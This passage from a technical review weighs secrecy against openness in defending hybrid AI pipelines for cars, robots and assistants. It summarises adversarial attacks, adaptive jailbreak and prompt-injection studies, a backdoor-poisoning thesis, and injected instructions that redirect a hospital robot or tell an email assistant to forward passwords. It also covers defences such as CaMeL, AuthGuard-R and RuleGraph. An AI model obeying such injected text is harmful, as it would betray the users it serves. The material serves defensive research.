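| Neither | 2,500 hours | 4 × 2,500 = 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 hours | 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 hours |

If neither side can read the code, the attacker works four times more slowly, but the testers leave four times as many opportunities for attack. A manufacturer would prefer that only its own testers have the code. Anderson replies that tens of thousands of outside users soon test a commercial product without the code, and that their testing quickly outweighs that of the company's staff.

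That reply seems weaker for a driving system. Ordinary driving will reveal that a planner stops for parked bicycles, but it is unlikely to reveal a pattern calculated to hide a pedestrian. The manufacturer's own engineers, who have the code, probably do most of the searching for such patterns. Secrecy could then keep its fourfold advantage. In the fleet example, a factor of four would raise the development cost from 5 to 20 euros a car.

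Anderson's proof assumes a large number of independent flaws that people discover at random and repair immediately, so he presents the result as a way to find out which real-world conditions matter. Learned modules violate most of these assumptions. Attackers can use gradients instead of testing at random, and retraining may not repair a flaw.

The flaws are also often related, so finding one can lead to others. In Anderson's own example, banks had used special processors for some 20 years to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. No attacks were published in that time because the design was relatively obscure and few people outside the payment industry studied it. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, which left the technology largely ineffective.

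Another of Anderson's examples supports keeping individual flaws secret. In it, a system has a million flaws, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000, but there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. If neural networks have flaws in such numbers, repairing the ones that outsiders report will hardly make them safer. Anderson credits the security researcher Eric Rescorla with the further point that publishing a flaw can then do net harm, because systems that nobody has updated become trivial to attack.

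Anderson also describes how obscure proprietary designs make it easier for suppliers to push liability onto one another. A smartcard may combine a chip from one company, an operating system from another and security components from several more, and its resistance to an attack can depend on how they interact. Suppliers of hybrid pipelines could shift liability in the same way. If one company supplies a car's detector and another its planner, and neither shows the other its design, both may also overlook a weakness at the interface that an attacker can find by testing the finished car.

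### What it is worth to hide a defence

Anderson and Swire reason about secrecy without measuring its value. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures the value of one small secret: whether the maker of an image classifier has hardened it against altered images. The secret does not include the network's weights, its architecture or the type of defence, and none of the systems had a planner.

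The experiments used 181 classifiers and nine attack methods on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The attacker altered images using a surrogate classifier, then had one attempt at an unseen target classifier. Either classifier could be defended or undefended. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the target's error rate, averaged over all nine methods.

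| Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Attackers did better on average when their surrogate matched the target, except with two of the weakest methods on ImageNet. The surrogate did not need the same defence as the target, and its robustness made little difference, so it helped an attacker to know only that the target had some defence.

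Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. If the defender announces whether the model is defended, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. If the defender conceals it, both sides have to choose without knowing what the other has done. These are the target's total error rates on ImageNet with one of the stronger attacks, including mistakes it would have made anyway:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
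|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce which model is in use picks the defended one. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. If the defender can keep the choice secret, the best strategy is to choose at random, using the undefended model 21.5 per cent of the time. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

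The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss from disclosure was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

Secrecy adds so little protection because a sensible attacker will assume that the target is defended. In the ImageNet example, an attacker who wrongly used an undefended surrogate would get only 30.01 per cent, so a company gains 6.4 points of protection from concealment only if its attackers make this mistake.

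The small remaining advantage also fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than it first appears to. The defender could publish the figure of 21.5 per cent and lose nothing, because the attacker has no better response even when the odds are public. Only the result of the random draw has to stay secret, and that result is more like a key than a design, because a defender with both models ready could draw again after a leak.

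Fenaux and colleagues see their result as a sign of a general conflict between transparency and security. This goes beyond their evidence, since their experiment varied only one yes-or-no fact about image classifiers. Publishing a planner's complete design reveals much more and could harm the defender much more, but their figures don't measure how much. Fenaux and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot query the target. An attacker who could query it might be able to find out whether it was defended before choosing a surrogate.

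### False confidence and lost scrutiny

Opponents of secrecy can accept that it can make attacks harder, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) do in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, which applies the experience of computer security to debates about open AI. If engineers use the best available protections and then decline to explain them, attackers have to do extra work to find out what they are. Opponents object to using secrecy as the main protection.

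One argument against keeping a design secret is that secrecy creates false confidence. A weakness exists whether or not anyone has described it, and hiding the design does not stop a determined attacker from finding it. A manufacturer that has heard of no attacks may conclude that its pipeline is secure, when perhaps no outsider has yet had a reason to look. The banks could have concluded the same about their PIN processors at any time before 2000.

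The other argument against secrecy is that it reduces outside scrutiny. Hall and colleagues argue that security improved because researchers could examine systems, report what they found and eventually publish it, which also taught other designers what to avoid. They recommend telling the developer about a flaw before the public, so that there is time to fix it. Their argument is based on decades of practice in the field rather than a measured comparison of open and secret systems.

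Research on hybrid pipelines provides some support for openness. PlanFuzz could run its guided search on Apollo and Autoware only because their source code was public, and KataGo's openness helped researchers find the ring attack and helped KataGo's developer respond to it. Secrecy kept researchers from examining the closed program FineArt directly, but it did not protect FineArt from the ring attack.

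Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix flaws promptly. HyLEAP has been open since 2019, but after the 2022 study the BSI was still looking for a student to try attacks on it. A manufacturer that published its planner might attract more attackers than reviewers. It could reduce that risk by instead giving the design to selected testers in confidence, though a small group will probably find fewer flaws than the public would.

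### Why uninformed tests make a defence look stronger

Secrecy also distorts the evidence about whether a defence works. Suppose an engineer adds a new check to a pipeline and tests it against 1,000 known attacks, of which it stops 990. The attacks all predate the check, so none was designed to get past it. The 99 per cent result shows that the check works against attackers who do not know about it, but not how well it would work against someone who had spent a week studying it.

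Carlini and colleagues consider a test against uninformed attackers a bare minimum that does not show how a defence will perform against later attacks, and they recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A system that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand an uninformed one, but the reverse does not follow. For example, defences that obstruct the gradient stop standard attacks but often fail against attacks adapted to them.

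Researchers usually test such attacks with undefended surrogates only, and figures from Fenaux and colleagues show how much this can understate the threat. On defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best attack prepared with an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points to the error rate, while the best attack prepared with a defended surrogate added 17.2 points against the same defences.

The gap is even larger for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against attempts to make such models produce harmful material or follow an outsider's instructions. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In one set of tests, a fixed collection of attacks succeeded as little as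 1 per cent of the time against two defences, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario.

These results are strong evidence against trusting the original tests, but they don't measure the value of secrecy. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. The attackers also learned from the model's responses, so knowledge of the design explains only part of the improvement. None of the defences was a planner that limits what a learned module can do.

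An evaluator could measure how much of a hybrid pipeline's protection depends on secrecy by having two teams attack it with the same computing power and number of attempts, but giving only one team the complete design. If the informed team succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts and the uninformed team in 10 per cent, secrecy would account for the 70-point difference, and the manufacturer could lose that protection in a single leak.

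## Defences that hold when the attacker knows the design

The BSI study predicts that hybrid pipelines will deter attackers because they are hard to understand. But the rule-based part could also protect the system by enforcing a limit that attackers cannot get past even after reading the code. With the fix for optimisation layers, for example, attackers who knew all the network's weights still could not make the solver return an undefined result. Such a defence depends on its rules and information being correct, and few researchers have tested one against attacks designed to get around it.

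### Rejecting implausible readings

In a consistency check, a rule-based module compares the network's output with facts from another source and rejects the output if they conflict. In the motorway example from Müller and colleagues, stickers make the network read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. The module rejects the reading because motorways have no stop signs, and it issues an alert with an explanation.

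The check guarantees that the car never acts on a reading that breaks a rule, provided that the rules are correct and the car has correctly identified the type of road. An attacker who has read the rules still cannot make the car obey a stop sign on a motorway. But the attacker can also use the rules to work out which false readings will pass, and will choose the most useful one. For example, if the stickers make a limit of 80 km/h look like 120, the reading passes the check because both limits are normal on a motorway.

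The check is stronger when its facts come from a source that the attack does not affect. For example, stickers on a sign do not change the map that identifies the road as a motorway. Müller and colleagues also describe a method by Yang and others that looks for contradictions within the image. If an attack makes the classifier report a cat, the rules may show that a cat is unlikely to have doors or hover above train tracks. But if a neural network also detects the doors and tracks, an attacker who knows about the check can try to change those detections too.

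A manufacturer can publish the rules but must stop outsiders from changing them. Müller and colleagues describe an intruder who adds a false rule to match an object the intruder has designed. When that object appears on the road, the network classifies it correctly, but the rule-based module gives a different result. A car that monitors such mismatches might pull over needlessly, and one with an entangled pipeline might drive past a stop sign at 50 km/h. This example conflicts with their summary, where they write that a corrupted check could make matters worse only by disguising an attack on the network.

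### Training a network with rules

Researchers have also tried using rules to train the network instead of rejecting its outputs in operation. Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and to predict attributes of each sign, such as its shape, colour and icon. A set of rules lists the attributes that each sign should have. Training penalises the network when it is confident about the sign but not about the matching attributes. Leaving out some adjustable weights, the formula is

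*penalty = −ln(product of the attribute probabilities / probability of the sign)*

and the penalty is zero if the fraction is 1 or more. In an invented example, the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, an octagonal shape 0.95, red 0.9 and the stop icon 0.95. The fraction is 0.90, so the penalty is only 0.10. If an attack cuts the icon's probability to 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.19 and the penalty rises to 1.66.

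The attacker in the tests knew the network's weights and followed its gradient for several steps, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some of the networks had also trained on attacked images, made either this way or with a weaker, one-step attack.

| Training | Correct on unaltered signs | Correct under the several-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.5% |
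| Rules only | 97.9% | 19.9% |
| One-step attacks | 96.5% | 35.0% |
| One-step attacks and rules | 98.2% | 42.7% |
| Several-step attacks | 4.5% | 38.7% |
| Several-step attacks and rules | 98.5% | 56.0% |

Rules alone made the network slightly easier to fool. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report a gain of 17 percentage points from adding rules to training on several-step attacks, but the network trained without rules is a poor comparison. It recognised only 4.5 per cent of unaltered signs, far fewer than under attack, which suggests that something went wrong in its training or testing. Rules added about 8 points for the networks trained on one-step attacks, which are a fairer comparison. The best network still misread 44 per cent of the attacked signs.

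These attacks used the network's weights but did not target the rules. One of the training penalties treats signs with the same attributes, such as different speed limits, as equivalent. It therefore doesn't discourage the network from confusing a limit of 30 with one of 80, although the ordinary training objective does. An informed attacker might look for this kind of confusion, but the experiments do not include such an attack.

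In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) tested a similar idea against poisoning. The attack, WaNet, trains a network to misclassify images that contain a hidden trigger, here a slight warping of the image. Hamar compared several sets of constraints under attacks of different strengths and concluded that built-in knowledge can make a network more robust, but only under certain conditions. Varying an attack's strength does not test what happens when the attacker adapts to the constraints, for example by choosing a false class that satisfies them all. Neither study therefore shows how well the rules would withstand an attacker who had read them.

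### Checking a robot's plan before it moves

A language model can turn a request such as "bring the medicine to the nurse" into a list of robot actions. An attacker may disguise a harmful instruction as an ordinary task. A plan checker examines the actions before the robot carries them out, and blocks or changes any plan that breaks a safety rule.

Some checkers use formal logic. In RoboGuard, a language model translates general safety rules into logical formulas for the current scene, and a conventional program tests the plan against them. This guarantees that every approved plan satisfies the formulas, but the formulas may be wrong. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction that included leaving an oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote a formula that prohibited switching the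 oven off instead of on. The program applied this formula correctly and approved the plan. Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in the paper's experiments did so because of a faulty formula.

Taheri and colleagues built RuleGraph, which spreads safety checks over several stages. It splits an instruction into parts and discards the harmful ones. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, such as never touching a person while holding a knife. A language model judges whether each plan obeys its rule, and the planner revises any that does not. The system merges the plans in pairs and checks each merged plan against the combined rules, so with eight rules it needs at most three rounds of merging. The planner also explains why its plan is safe, but the judge never receives the explanation, so a persuasive one cannot affect the decision.

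They compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard, SafePlan and a third system, the simplest, which makes one plan and has a language model judge it. SafePlan screens the instruction, writes conditions that the plan must meet and then checks the plan against them. In the adaptive test, the attacking program rewrote each harmful instruction repeatedly and had access to the target's internal decisions, including the reasons for rejecting earlier attempts.

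| System | Successful attacks prepared in advance | Successful adaptive white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One plan and one judge | 3 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| RoboGuard | 4 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| SafePlan | 2 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| RuleGraph | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

Without any defence, 69 of the 70 prepared attacks succeeded. The checkers therefore provided most of the protection, and an attacker who could see their internal decisions gained at most four more successes out of 70. Part of that gain may have come from repeated attempts instead.

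RuleGraph had the best result of the four, but Taheri and colleagues do not claim that it can stop every attack. It still relies on a language model to judge whether a plan obeys the rules, and although all 70 attack attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. The adaptive test also used only purely harmful instructions, so a checker that refused everything would have earned a perfect score. In separate tests without an adaptive attacker, RuleGraph completed all 40 harmless instructions. It also correctly handled 84 per cent of 97 mostly mixed instructions, carrying out the legitimate parts and leaving out the harmful ones. The other three checkers managed 16 to 20 per cent, mainly because they accepted or rejected each instruction as a whole.

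### Signed orders for a robot

A plan can be physically safe even if no one ordered it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a checker that tests only for physical danger approves the change.

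The AuthGuard-R system stores each order in a mission token. The token specifies which robot may act, what it may do, which objects and places are involved and when the order expires. The person responsible signs the token with a secret digital key. The language model can propose any action, but a conventional program checks each proposal against the token. Text from a camera, a document or the model cannot change what the token allows. The robot acts only if the proposal passes both this check and a separate safety check.

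Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker's chance of making the robot do anything outside the signed mission is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same hash (a short digital fingerprint). Good cryptography makes both negligible. The proof assumes that the attacker does not have the signing key, that the checking program has no errors, and that the robot has correct information about its own state.

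The algorithm is public. An operator would normally keep the mission tokens private, but the proof holds even if an attacker can choose missions and see the signed tokens. Anyone who reads a token learns where the robot is going, but changing the destination from "101" to "103" makes the signature invalid. The robot also rejects a token that has expired or that belongs to another robot. Only the signing key has to stay secret, and the operator can replace it without redesigning the robot, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

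Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 actions that were safe but unauthorised. A safety check alone approved all 11. With AuthGuard-R added, the system blocked all of them and still allowed seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 trials in which they used false instructions to try to mislead a language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions.

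In half of the trials, a second language model rewrote the false instruction after seeing the planner's reply. These attacks adapted to the planner but not to AuthGuard-R. An attacker who targeted AuthGuard-R would look for errors in the checking program or for missions that allow too much. The researchers found one such mission by accident. It was meant to let the robot return to its base only when the battery was low, but it left out that condition, so the program approved an unnecessary return until they added it. They describe the results as preliminary and have not yet tested the system on a robot or in a full simulation.

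### Fixing the plan before reading the data

AuthGuard-R blocks a wrong action after a manipulated model has proposed it, so the delivery may not be completed. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, prevents outside text from influencing the plan. It protects software assistants that handle e-mail, files and payments. It is also a hybrid pipeline, because it combines language models with a conventional program that enforces strict rules.

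Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Anna the minutes of Monday's meeting. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the minutes, looks up Anna's address and sends the file. The program's steps are then fixed. A second language model reads outside text and extracts values from it, such as the address, but it cannot send e-mails or use any other tool. If the minutes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the first model never receives it, and the program contains no step for sending passwords.

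The attacker could still corrupt a value that the program uses, for example by planting a false address for Anna. CaMeL therefore attaches permissions to every value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. When the program combines values, the result keeps all their restrictions. Before each action, CaMeL checks these permissions against a policy. If the policy allows only people who attended the meeting to receive the minutes, CaMeL does not send them to the false address.

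CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add steps to the plan and that data goes only where the policies allow. This holds if the user's request is genuine and the policies and the enforcing program are correct, but none of them has to be secret. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for such assistants, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. It is poorly suited to some tasks, such as doing whatever an e-mail says, because the planner is not allowed to read the e-mail and so cannot work out the steps.

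### Authenticating the links between modules

An intruder who can alter messages inside a system could let a checker approve one action and then replace it with another. To prevent this, Müller and colleagues recommend authentication and encryption, which they found missing in 2022. For CriSGen, the scenario generator that passes files between programs, they suggest combining the rule-based programs into a single block so that there are no files to intercept. The driving simulator has to remain separate, so its link still needs authentication.

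In one common method, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender calculates a short code from the key, the message and a counter, and attaches the code to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. An intruder who doesn't have the key can change "brake" to "accelerate", but cannot calculate the new code and has practically no chance of guessing it. Because the counter changes with each message, the receiver also rejects a genuine "accelerate" message that an intruder has recorded and sent again later.

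Message authentication guarantees that a message comes from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it in transit. Knowing the message format, the network's weights or the planner's thresholds does not help an attacker forge a message. But the guarantee fails if the attacker controls the module that sends the message. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the attacker replaced the steering output from inside the vehicle's software, and might have been able to use that software's key as well.

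Authentication could also help investigators find the source of a fault. Müller and colleagues say that certifying the security of a hybrid system will require tests that can tell whether the planner, the network or the link between them has been corrupted. An invalid code points to the link. If a harmful message has a valid code, investigators should look at the module that sent it, or at what that module received.

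### When the description of the world is false

Authentication confirms who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. If a printed pattern makes a detector miss a pedestrian, the detector's wrong result still carries a valid authentication code. The other defences have the same weakness. Taheri and colleagues gave all four plan checkers a correct description of the robot's surroundings. If that description had listed a knife as a spoon, a plan to touch a person with it would have satisfied the rule about knives. CaMeL can send the right file to the right person even if an attacker has filled the file with false information.

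Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge this limit and mention a robot whose positioning system reports the wrong room. In an invented example, Station 101 covers a corridor from 10 to 14 metres and Station 103 covers it from 18 to 22 metres. A signed mission correctly allows the robot to hand over medicine only between 10 and 14 metres. But an attacker has shifted the robot's reported position by 8 metres, so its positioning system reports 12 metres when the robot is at 20.

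| Check | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mission signed and still valid? | Mission token | Pass |
| Is this the right package? | Package number | Pass |
| Is the robot between 10 and 14 metres? | Reported position of 12 metres | Pass |
| Has the robot stopped, with nobody in the way? | Wheel and distance sensors | Pass |

The robot hands over the medicine at Station 103, where a patient may receive a drug meant for someone else. The attacker did not forge a signature, break a rule or mislead the language model. Keeping the rule secret would have helped only if the attacker needed it to choose the size of the shift.

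A second, independent measurement of position would help. Suppose the robot also works out its position from a laser scan of the corridor and stops if the two results differ by more than 1 metre. If the scan correctly gives 20 metres, an attacker who can falsify only the first measurement cannot lower it below 19 metres without stopping the robot. Station 101 ends at 14 metres, so the robot cannot mistake Station 103 for Station 101. This protection still works if the attacker knows about the 1-metre limit, but it fails if the attacker can falsify both measurements, and it makes the robot easier for an attacker to stop.

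The 1-metre limit works in the corridor example because the stations are 4 metres apart. It would not have protected the vehicle in Roberts and colleagues' tests of OpenPlanner, where the vehicle crashed most often with errors of 20 to 25 centimetres.
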